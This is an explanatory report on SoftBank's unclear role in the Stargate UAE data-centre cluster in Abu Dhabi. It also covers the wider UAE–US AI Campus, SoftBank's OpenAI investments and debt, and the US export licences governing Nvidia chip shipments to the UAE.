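# SoftBank's role in Stargate UAE and the Abu Dhabi AI campus

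## The companies, the campus and the launch, January to May 2025

Stargate UAE is a cluster of computers for artificial intelligence (AI) under construction in Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Plans call for it to draw 1 gigawatt of electricity. Six companies announced the project on 22 May 2025: G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Oracle, a database and cloud computing company; Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips; Cisco, a maker of networking equipment; and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The cluster is the first part of the 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus.

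In their launch statement, the companies gave every partner a task except SoftBank, so its part in the project is the hardest to determine. SoftBank had already been investing Abu Dhabi's money since 2017, and in January 2025 it had co-founded the American venture that Stargate UAE is named after.

### SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's money

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank in 1981 to distribute packaged software for personal computers in Japan. The company has changed its main business several times since. It launched Yahoo! Japan in 1996, invested in the Chinese internet company Alibaba in 2000, and bought Vodafone's Japanese mobile business in 2006, the American carrier Sprint in 2013 and the British chip designer Arm in 2016. SoftBank's *Who We Are* (2026), part of its latest annual report, describes the company as a "strategic investment holding company". SoftBank measures its success by the value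 of its stakes in other firms, minus its debts, and does not consider it necessary to hold a majority in them. Such a company ordinarily contributes money to a venture, either its own or other people's.

SoftBank used the Vision Fund to invest other people's money alongside its own. In May 2017 SoftBank (2017) announced that the fund had a target of $100 billion and more than $93 billion of committed capital, which is money that investors have promised to pay in when the fund's managers ask for it. SoftBank itself promised $28 billion, including about $8.2 billion in the form of just under a quarter of Arm's shares. The other investors included Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Apple, Foxconn, Qualcomm, Sharp and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds.

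Mubadala's share was $15 billion, according to Gulf News' *Mubadala commits $15b to SoftBank Vision Fund*, roughly a sixth of the money raised by then. The parties signed in Riyadh during President Donald Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, said the investment was part of the UAE's effort to build an economy beyond oil, centred on technology.

The fund's record was mixed. In *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*, Hancock (2026) notes that Gulf funds were criticised for backing speculative technology companies and thinks some of the criticism was fair, since the Vision Fund's most notorious bet, the office-rental company WeWork, went bankrupt. But Abu Dhabi kept investing in technology, and by 2025 it was partnering with SoftBank again, this time in data centres.

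### The US Stargate Project

Trump announced the US Stargate Project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, with Son, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison beside him. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would start spending the first $100 billion at once, beginning in Texas. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment firm, provided the initial funding in exchange for ownership stakes. Son became chairman, and SoftBank took "financial responsibility" while OpenAI took "operational responsibility".

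SoftBank was responsible for Stargate's financing but would not provide all the money itself. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?*, SoftBank was to raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders. SoftBank and OpenAI were the largest equity investors. The partners expected the remaining $400 billion to come from existing investors, new investors and more lenders.

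The ownership shares come from a press report, not the companies. *OpenAI, SoftBank commit US$19bil to Stargate AI data centre* (New Straits Times, 2025), a Reuters story, relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Altman had told colleagues OpenAI would hold 40 per cent. OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion, and Altman's remarks implied that SoftBank would also hold 40 per cent. Many later accounts state SoftBank's 40 per cent as fact, but it began as an inference from what Altman said about OpenAI's stake.

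Oracle and MGX would add a combined $7 billion, according to the same report in Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. The four contributions total $45 billion, so the partners still had to raise $55 billion of the first $100 billion, much of it by borrowing. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company and was then working for the White House, said that the partners did not have the money. Altman denied it. Musk's doubt was reasonable, though he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had raised about $20 billion in its history, some of it as credit for cloud computing, and was now promising $19 billion to a single venture.

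The venture itself made little progress in its first year. The Information reported in February 2026 that it had hired no staff and was not actively developing any data centres, as covered in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had been arguing over who was responsible for what. Other companies did build data centres under the Stargate name, so the name does not reliably show who owns a site. At Abilene in Texas, for instance, the developer is a joint venture of Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and Oracle is the tenant.

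SoftBank was also buying shares in OpenAI, separately from its January pledge to fund data centres that OpenAI would use. On 31 March 2025 it committed to invest up to $40 billion in the company, with other investors taking part of the sum, and in April it invested the first $7.5 billion through its second Vision Fund, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). By the Abu Dhabi launch, SoftBank therefore stood to gain financially from OpenAI's growth wherever OpenAI got its computing power.

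### G42, MGX and their chairman

The government of Abu Dhabi set up MGX, the fourth investor in the US Stargate Project, in March 2024 to invest in AI. Its target was $100 billion in assets, and its founding partners were Mubadala and G42. G42, founded in 2018, is more an operating business than a fund. It runs companies in cloud computing, health care, satellites and data analysis, and its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

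Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both G42 and MGX. He also controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He is the UAE's national security adviser, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and he chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Al Mubarak, the Mubadala chief who signed up to the Vision Fund, also sits on that council and on G42's board, and is vice-chairman of MGX.

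SoftBank's fellow investor in the US Stargate Project and the builder of Stargate UAE have the same chairman, who also advises the UAE's president on national security. For a foreign partner, Abu Dhabi's state funds, main AI company and security establishment are therefore not really separate counterparties.

### 15 May 2025: the campus

On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to the UAE, he and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on a 10-square-mile site (about 26 square kilometres). G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity, and the site would also have a science park.

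The intended users were American "hyperscalers", the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run the largest cloud computing services. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and users get faster responses from a data centre that is closer to them. The two governments reserved the computing power for the hyperscalers and for other cloud providers that the governments approved. They also tied the campus to a wider AI agreement, and its supply of American chips depends on that agreement.

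Work on a first 1-gigawatt data centre started at the same time. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that officials now expected to spread the later parts of the campus across the country because of Iranian attacks.

### 22 May 2025: the cluster

A week after the presidents' ceremony, the six companies signed their partnership for that first gigawatt. Sheikh Mohamed attended the signing, Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 teams up with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia*. SoftBank's copy of the joint statement, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), describes how the work would be divided. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, which combine AI processors with central processors that use Arm's technology. Cisco would provide the network connections and security. SoftBank was the sixth partner.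 The companies expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026.

Son went to Abu Dhabi for the launch. In the official photograph, he stands in a row with Sheikh Mohamed, Sheikh Tahnoon, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Al Mubarak, whose own fund had invested in Son's fund eight years earlier, stands at the end of the row.

The project was also the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI (2025) had launched on 7 May, saying that many governments had asked for a Stargate of their own. OpenAI offered to help them build domestic data centres, which would give them more control over their data, and to provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. It also proposed a jointly funded start-up fund in each country. Partner countries would in turn invest in the wider Stargate programme. OpenAI wanted ten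 such projects in the first phase and described them as a way to spread "democratic AI", a label that fits the UAE poorly because the country is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

The UAE deal followed this pattern closely. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described "dual investments" in a cluster in Abu Dhabi and, with Emirati money, in Stargate sites in the United States. The UAE was also to become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The meaning of "Stargate" had changed since January, when it was a company with four investors and Son as chairman. In May OpenAI used the word for its own "AI infrastructure platform", of which Abu Dhabi was the first site abroad.

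### Megawatts, and the difference between cluster and campus

Developers usually give the size of an AI data centre in watts, which measure how fast it uses energy, rather than in floor area or number of chips. AI chips need a steady supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat uses more electricity. The power that reaches a site therefore limits how many chips can run there at once. The power supply is also the slowest part to change. An operator can replace chips after a few years, but power stations, grid connections and cooling plant take years to build and stay in place for decades.

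Megawatts are an imperfect measure of a site's computing capacity. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so 200 megawatts of 2026 equipment can do far more work than 200 megawatts of 2023 equipment. Developers do not always say whether their figure covers only the computers or the cooling as well. Announced figures give the power a site should eventually be able to draw, which may be many times what it draws in its first year.

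One gigawatt is enough for about a million homes, according to the rule of thumb in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. That would put national demand at around 20 gigawatts. The other figures in the table are scaled from these two estimates.

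| | Planned power | Homes with the same demand | Share of current UAE demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | 200,000 | 1% |
| Stargate UAE (the cluster) | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | 5% |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 gigawatts | 5 million | 25% |

The six companies' announcement of 22 May covers the middle row, the 1-gigawatt cluster. The bottom row is the plan for the full campus, which the two presidents unveiled. Other American companies may fill the remaining 4 gigawatts. Press reports often confuse the cluster with the campus. For example, Hancock gives about $30 billion as the cost of the entire campus, while The Straits Times gives the same figure for the cluster.

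The phrase "first phase" is also used inconsistently. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce used "Phase 1" to mean the full gigawatt. In December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts had been completed, and a photo caption in it described the first phase of the campus as complete. Those two buildings account for 20% of Stargate UAE's planned power and 4% of the campus's.

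## What SoftBank committed to, May 2025 to December 2026

When the six companies announced the cluster, five committed to specific roles in it. The partners disclosed no such role for SoftBank, and Son did not add one in his message to shareholders a year later.

### The launch statement and the memorandum

SoftBank's copy of the statement names the builder and the operators, then lists Cisco, "offering its zero-trust security and AI-ready connectivity", followed by SoftBank Group and Nvidia with its GB300 systems. (Zero-trust security means checking every user and device, even inside the network.) The list includes roles for Cisco and Nvidia but none for SoftBank.

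The executives also did not specify what SoftBank was committing to. Ellison talked about Oracle's cloud, and Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, talked about Cisco's networks. Son recalled the American launch in January and said SoftBank was "proud to support the UAE's leap forward". He also praised "bold investments", without saying who would make them.

In the press release, SoftBank claimed no financial role in the Abu Dhabi project. Four months earlier, it had taken "financial responsibility" for the US Stargate Project, which involved two of the same partners. The most likely explanation for the difference is that SoftBank had not promised any money to the Abu Dhabi project by 22 May. The press release is not conclusive, because six companies had to agree on the wording and SoftBank may still have been negotiating.

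Robbins and the other partners, including SoftBank, signed a document that Cisco called a memorandum of understanding in its announcement, which appears in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco to join Stargate UAE consortium as a preferred tech partner*. According to Cisco, the memorandum "envisions" the construction of the data centre.

Companies use such memoranda to record what they intend to do before they have negotiated contracts. A memorandum usually does not oblige a signatory to spend money or deliver anything, though clauses on matters such as confidentiality and governing law are often binding. Whatever the document is called, a court would look at whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce, so a memorandum with a price, a quantity and a delivery date could amount to a contract. Neither Cisco nor SoftBank set out the terms of this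 memorandum in its announcement.

Most of the partners would take on their real obligations in later contracts: construction contracts for G42, purchase orders for Nvidia and Cisco, and leases or service agreements for OpenAI and Oracle. SoftBank's equivalent would be an agreement to buy shares in the project or lend to it.

### Who pays, and for what

The partners did not publish a budget at the launch or say how they would share the cost. The closest statement on funding came a week earlier, when the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that G42 would lead a consortium "with US partners to build and invest" in AI infrastructure. This suggests that G42 would have the main responsibility for paying, but it does not specify how much the American companies would contribute, and "US partners" may not include SoftBank, which is Japanese.

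Abu Dhabi has a builder and plenty of money, and there is little sign that it now needs capital from SoftBank. In 2017, SoftBank needed Abu Dhabi's capital for its Vision Fund. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is responsible for the campus's infrastructure, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by a Saudi newspaper. The same story reports that MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI investment funds ever.

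Emirati companies therefore probably pay for the buildings and the power supply. It is less clear who pays for the chips, which are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre. Data centre owners often borrow against the rent their tenants have agreed to pay, so OpenAI and Oracle could cover much of the cost over time even if they put in nothing at the start. None of these arrangements requires money from SoftBank.

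The only widely quoted price is $30 billion. Reuters, in The Straits Times, gave that figure for the cluster, while Hancock gave it for the whole campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) also applied it to the campus while relaying the Reuters story, so the cluster's price seems to have been mistaken for the larger project's as the story was repeated.

The $30 billion figure is best read as the cost of Stargate UAE alone, as Reuters reported it. Spread over the full campus's 5 gigawatts, it would come to $6 billion per gigawatt, which is far too little for a site full of Nvidia's most advanced systems. AI data centres typically cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, including chips. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $150 billion. The $30 billion is a press figure, and Reuters did not break it down by item or by partner.

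Some press accounts call SoftBank an "investor" in the Abu Dhabi project. The label comes from SoftBank's investment in the US Stargate Project, since many reports treat Stargate UAE as a branch of that project. Bloomberg, for example, describes the cluster as the first foreign foothold of OpenAI's main infrastructure joint venture. If that were literally true, SoftBank would own part of the cluster through its stake in the venture.

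But SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* describes the purpose of the US Stargate Project as building infrastructure for OpenAI "in the United States". The launch statement for Abu Dhabi gives that venture no part in owning or building the cluster. The shared Stargate name may also be falling out of use. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped it from newer projects, and that the campus had reportedly stopped using it for its first phase.

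### SoftBank's accounts and Son's message

The note on purchase commitments in SoftBank's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) has no item for the UAE. The total was ¥3.24 trillion ($20.3 billion) at 31 March 2026, mostly for equipment, intangible assets and unfinished investments. A company's accounts are a better guide to its promises than its press releases, because accounting rules require it to disclose certain sums it has agreed to pay but has not yet paid.

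The total includes ¥448.7 billion ($2.8 billion) that SoftBank had promised to joint ventures. Elsewhere in the accounts, SoftBank gives the same sum as the unpaid part of its promise to GreenBox Systems, a warehouse-automation venture. The whole amount was therefore for GreenBox and includes nothing for a joint venture in Abu Dhabi.

SoftBank disclosed far more about its separate $30 billion commitment to OpenAI, giving the date of each payment, the valuation and the fund that would make the investment.

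The missing UAE item is good evidence against a large, unconditional promise, but weaker evidence against a small or conditional one. SoftBank's total leaves out commitments that still depend on regulatory approval or certain other conditions, such as its $5.4 billion purchase of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering group. A promise to Abu Dhabi might well be conditional too, since the project depends on American export licences.

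A 5 per cent share of a $30 billion cluster would cost $1.5 billion, or about 0.4 per cent of SoftBank's $380 billion in assets, so SoftBank could also have included it in the total without naming it. The $19 billion that SoftBank was widely reported to have pledged to the US Stargate Project does not appear among the joint-venture commitments in these accounts either.

In his annual message to shareholders, *CEO Message*, dated 24 June 2026, Son (2026) named two data-centre projects, in Ohio and France, but did not mention Abu Dhabi. SoftBank had announced the Ohio site in March, with 10 gigawatts of power generation and a 10-gigawatt data centre. In May, it announced that it would develop and operate 5 gigawatts in France, as much as the entire UAE–US AI Campus.

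Stargate UAE differs from the projects he included in SoftBank's role, not simply in location or size. At 1 gigawatt, it would be a large data centre by almost any standard. SoftBank is a developer in Ohio and both developer and operator in France. In August 2026 it also became a landlord, when its company SB Energy leased a 10-gigawatt campus to OpenAI (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SoftBank's subsidiary Energy Global also develops and builds data centres, but SoftBank (2026) describes the subsidiary's business as being in the United States.

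Still, Son did not mention the US Stargate Project by name either, even though SoftBank is part of it. SoftBank left both Stargates out of the company timeline in its 2026 annual report, while including Ohio and France. Son also had a reason to be discreet about the Abu Dhabi site, which Iran's armed forces had publicly threatened in April. His message makes it unlikely that SoftBank has a leading role there, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

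In September 2026, Reuters asked the partners about changes to the project, and SoftBank declined to comment, according to The Straits Times. G42 and OpenAI both said that work was progressing, while Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco did not respond. Those three companies have well-defined roles, so SoftBank's refusal is weak evidence about its own unclear role.

### What SoftBank gains through OpenAI

SoftBank could profit from the cluster even without a share in it, mainly through OpenAI. It first invested in OpenAI in September 2024 and has since paid in $64.6 billion. The table's figures up to April 2026 come from the Japanese edition of SoftBank's annual report, *財務セクション* (2026).

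| Payment to OpenAI | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2025 | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $9.7 billion |
| December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Other investments, year to March 2026 | $2.4 billion | $34.6 billion |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $44.6 billion |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $54.6 billion |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $64.6 billion |

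SoftBank made the last two payments on time. It confirmed the July payment in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and the October one in its November results, which the Chinese business news site 每经网 covered in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). SoftBank now holds about 13 per cent of OpenAI, up from the roughly 11 per cent it reported in December 2025. SoftBank's calculation excludes the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's warrant, a right to acquire more shares. If the foundation used it, SoftBank's percentage would fall somewhat.

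SoftBank has documented its stake in OpenAI, and the partners have documented OpenAI's role as an operator of Stargate UAE. SoftBank's gain from the cluster is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because more computing power should let OpenAI serve more customers and train better models, which should make the company more valuable. For every $1 billion the cluster added to the value of OpenAI's existing shares, SoftBank's 13 per cent stake would gain about $130 million, before deducting the share owed to outside investors in its second Vision Fund.

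SoftBank applied this reasoning to the American venture when it announced its 2025 investment, saying it wanted to support OpenAI's growth and "capture the benefits of that growth" in the value of its own holdings. The same reasoning applies to Abu Dhabi, but the site is a small part of OpenAI's plans. The full cluster would have a tenth of the capacity OpenAI has leased from SB Energy, and the first 200 megawatts a fiftieth. SoftBank also collects rent from the SB Energy campus but has no known income from the Emirati one.

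### The US venture, Arm and Nvidia

SoftBank has a second, less certain interest in the Abu Dhabi deal, which also promised Emirati money for Stargate in the United States. Any Emirati money that reaches the US venture reduces what SoftBank has to raise elsewhere. This may be the best explanation of why Son was at the launch, but it is a guess. No partner has said that SoftBank joined for this reason, and Emirati money can go into American data centres in which SoftBank has no share.

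SoftBank's most direct commercial link to the equipment is its ownership of Arm, which licenses its processor designs to other companies. Licensees generally pay a fee for access and a royalty on each chip they ship. The GB300's central processor, Grace, is Arm-based, so Arm should earn royalties from Stargate UAE whatever SoftBank does in Abu Dhabi.

Arm's royalties from the site are probably small. One GB300 rack holds 36 Grace processors and draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so 1 gigawatt could run at most about 7,400 racks, or 270,000 processors. Arm does not publish its royalty on Grace, but at an illustrative $100 a processor, the whole cluster would bring in about $27 million. SoftBank valued its holding in Arm at ¥19.1 trillion, or about $119 billion, in March 2026. Overall demand for AI chips matters a great deal to that valuation, but one site in Abu Dhabi has almost no effect on it.

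SoftBank also owned shares in Nvidia, the cluster's chip supplier, but sold them all for $5.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The sale ended one of its financial links to the project while it was raising money for OpenAI.

### Can SoftBank afford its plans?

SoftBank would have to fund any investment in Abu Dhabi alongside its commitments elsewhere, so doubts about its finances matter there too. Those doubts go back at least to the day after the US Stargate Project launched, when Musk questioned its funding. In August 2025, SoftBank admitted that the project was behind schedule.

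Debt has since become the bigger worry. SoftBank's interest-bearing debt, including leases, rose from ¥18.9 trillion to ¥25.7 trillion (about $160 billion) in the year to March 2026. That month it arranged a $40 billion bridge facility, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding, and set aside $30 billion of it for OpenAI. Quartz reported that the rating agency S&P also lowered its outlook on SoftBank from "stable" to "negative" that month, warning that the OpenAI investment could weaken SoftBank's financial capacity and leave it with assets that are harder to sell.

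Some lenders seem to have had similar concerns. In May, according to a 每经网 headline, SoftBank cut its target for a loan secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI was still private, so a lender could not quickly sell the shares if SoftBank failed to repay.

SoftBank says it has enough cash. In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), it promised to keep enough to cover at least two years of bond redemptions. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, repeated the point on the May earnings call, citing ¥3.5 trillion of available funds. By November SoftBank had repaid the bridge loans it took out for the 2026 OpenAI payments, though it funded October's instalment with new bonds issued in September. It had met its commitment to OpenAI in full, but at least part of it was now financed by longer-term debt.

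By SoftBank's own measure, its holdings have grown faster than its debt. Net debt rose from ¥5.7 trillion in March 2025 to ¥8.2 trillion a year later, but fell from 18 to 17 per cent of the value of the holdings. Most of the increase in the holdings came from Arm and from the second Vision Fund, whose gains were almost entirely from OpenAI. A fall in AI valuations would lower the value of both, just when SoftBank might need to sell assets.

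Investors appear to share some of the doubt. Son wrote in June 2026 that SoftBank's holdings, minus its debts, were worth ¥74 trillion, while the stock market valued the company at ¥37 trillion. He takes the gap as a sign that the shares are too cheap, but it could equally mean that investors do not expect SoftBank to realise the full value of its stakes in OpenAI and Arm.

A cash shortage at SoftBank would affect Stargate UAE less than the projects in Ohio or France. If SoftBank has promised no money to Abu Dhabi, as the evidence suggests, a shortage would not stop construction there. It could still hurt OpenAI, which has relied on SoftBank for $64.6 billion and would have to pay for its part of the cluster with less help from its largest outside backers.

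## The US–UAE agreement on AI chips and the export licences

Stargate UAE could probably go ahead if SoftBank ran short of cash, but not if the US Commerce Department refused to license the chip exports. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and American law lets the government control where they go, even when they are made in Asia. Anyone who wants to ship advanced AI chips to Abu Dhabi needs an export licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, unless a rule exempts the buyer. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies to an American company equipping its own data centre in the UAE as well as to a sale to G42.

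### From licences to caps, 2023 to May 2025

The United States worried about chip sales to the Gulf mainly because of China. It had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies that could no longer buy them directly might obtain them through a third country. In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed permission to sell some of its best chips to certain customers in the Middle East, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries*.

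A general rule followed in October. Nvidia (2023) told investors that it would need licences for exports to many countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The rule covered data-centre chips such as the A100 and H100, as well as the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia warned that it had no assurance of getting a licence or a timely answer.

The UAE fell under the chip rule because the rule applied to every country in the Bureau's country group D:4 except Israel. Until July 2026, the Bureau kept the UAE in D:4, which covers concerns about missiles, and in D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

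In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power that most countries could import. But a company that passed strict vetting could import large quantities for data centres at specified locations without using up its country's allowance, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

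Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". On 15 May, when the caps would have taken effect, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the 5-gigawatt campus. The UAE no longer faced a fixed national limit, but it still needed Washington's approval because the 2023 licence requirement stayed in force.

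### What the two governments agreed

The agreement behind the campus is the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Both governments also promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and to set up a working group within 30 days. The short public text does not specify a number of chips or a delivery schedule.

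Sources told Reuters that the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 (story carried by KSL as *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). The sources said a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. These figures are best read as a ceiling that officials were discussing, and they do not oblige the United States to license any particular shipment.

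In return, according to the White House, as quoted by KSL, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE would therefore have to fund at least 1 gigawatt in the United States to match Stargate UAE, and 5 gigawatts to match the full campus. Matching the full campus could cost as much as the campus itself, roughly $150 billion.

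The wording gives the UAE wide discretion, since either a loan to an American developer or a share in the building would count, and the passage sets no deadline. It is also unclear how much of the money would be new. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) presented the visit's deals partly as an acceleration of $1.4 trillion that the UAE had already committed. Some of the money is meant for Stargate sites in the United States, so the bargain could ease SoftBank's own funding burden.

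The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. The published framework does not mention China. The White House spoke more generally of aligning Emirati national security regulations with American ones and preventing the diversion of chips to anyone the licence does not cover. The U.S. Department of Commerce added that the two countries would tighten identity checks on the campus's customers. The promise about China is therefore less well documented than the rest, though it is consistent with Washington's earlier pressure on G42. Microsoft's 2024 investment in the company came with an agreement, drawn up in consultation with both governments, that set binding standards for cybersecurity and export controls.

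According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 has since begun piloting the "Common Operating Picture", a monitoring system that gives American partners a live view of how American chips in the UAE are being used. It uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster down to each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the system as a voluntary step.

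A voluntary system is weaker than a licence condition because G42 could change it without breaching a licence. The monitoring also depends on knowing who the customers really are. If a Chinese company rented computers through a front company in a third country, the records would show an ordinary foreign customer unless the identity checks had caught it.

### The licences, October 2025 to July 2026

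In October 2025, Bloomberg reported the first approvals under the agreement, which were for American companies rather than G42. Microsoft confirmed the following month that it had received licences in September to ship GB300 processors to the UAE, with computing power equal to 60,400 older A100s. These licences were for Microsoft's own operations, so they are weak evidence about Stargate UAE.

On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Bureau was still discussing with them. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) makes clear that the approval is for an amount of computing power, so G42 could presumably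 use some of it on other chip designs.

The US government has more control over chips that an American company operates, because it can fine the company or prosecute its executives at home. With G42, it has to rely mainly on the licence conditions and on G42's wish to buy more chips later. That probably explains why American companies got their approvals first.

Stargate UAE does not fit neatly into either category, since G42 is building it and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The Commerce Department did not say whether G42's 35,000 chips were meant for the cluster. Any chips Oracle owns there would need an approval that covers Oracle, and G42's allowance would not limit them.

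The first delivery took another six months. According to the UAE Embassy's page, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and more were on the way. Hancock links the shipment to the campus. There is little doubt that the chips arrived, because although Al Otaiba had every reason to advertise progress, Washington could easily have contradicted a false claim. The size of the delivery and the share that went to Stargate UAE are unknown.

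On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE out of the two restricted groups and into A:5, a group of mostly close American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the Bureau also cited its export control officer in the UAE as a safeguard against diversion.

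The upgrade kept the licence requirement for AI chips, except for "approved entities" on a new list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* points out that the new rule mentions the UAE by name in order to keep this requirement. The exception applies only if the company receiving the chips and all of their users are on the list. This is a large change for those companies, which no longer need a licence for each purchase. G42's allowance of 35,000 would matter much less if G42 and the cluster's users were all on the list.

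Neither the November 2025 authorisation nor the published framework names SoftBank. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, Al Otaiba (2025) welcomed the decision and listed eight technology partners, including every company that launched Stargate UAE except SoftBank. SoftBank's absence would be expected if it neither owns nor operates the chips. It does not rule out a financial role, because export licences cover the companies that receive and use the goods and would not normally name a minority investor or lender.

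### How many chips 200 megawatts needs

The first stage of Stargate UAE could hold more than twice as many chips as the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025. A GB300 rack contains 72 AI processors and draws about 135 kilowatts, though the draw varies with the manufacturer and the workload. If a fifth of the first stage's 200 megawatts goes to cooling, storage, networking and electrical losses, the remaining 160 megawatts could power about 1,185 racks, or 85,000 processors.

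The comparison depends on what the department meant by a GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that joins two AI processors to one Grace central processor, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 70,000 AI processors. But Blackwell is the name of the AI processor, so the department's phrase "Blackwell chips" suggests it was counting individual processors. The table shows both interpretations, using the same assumptions about power.

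| | AI processors | Racks | Site power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's approval, counting single processors | 35,000 | 490 | 82 megawatts |
| G42's approval, counting modules | 70,000 | 970 | 164 megawatts |
| First stage of Stargate UAE | 85,000 | 1,185 | 200 megawatts |
| G42's reported share for one year | 100,000 | 1,390 | 234 megawatts |
| Reported total for one year | 500,000 | 6,940 | 1,170 megawatts |

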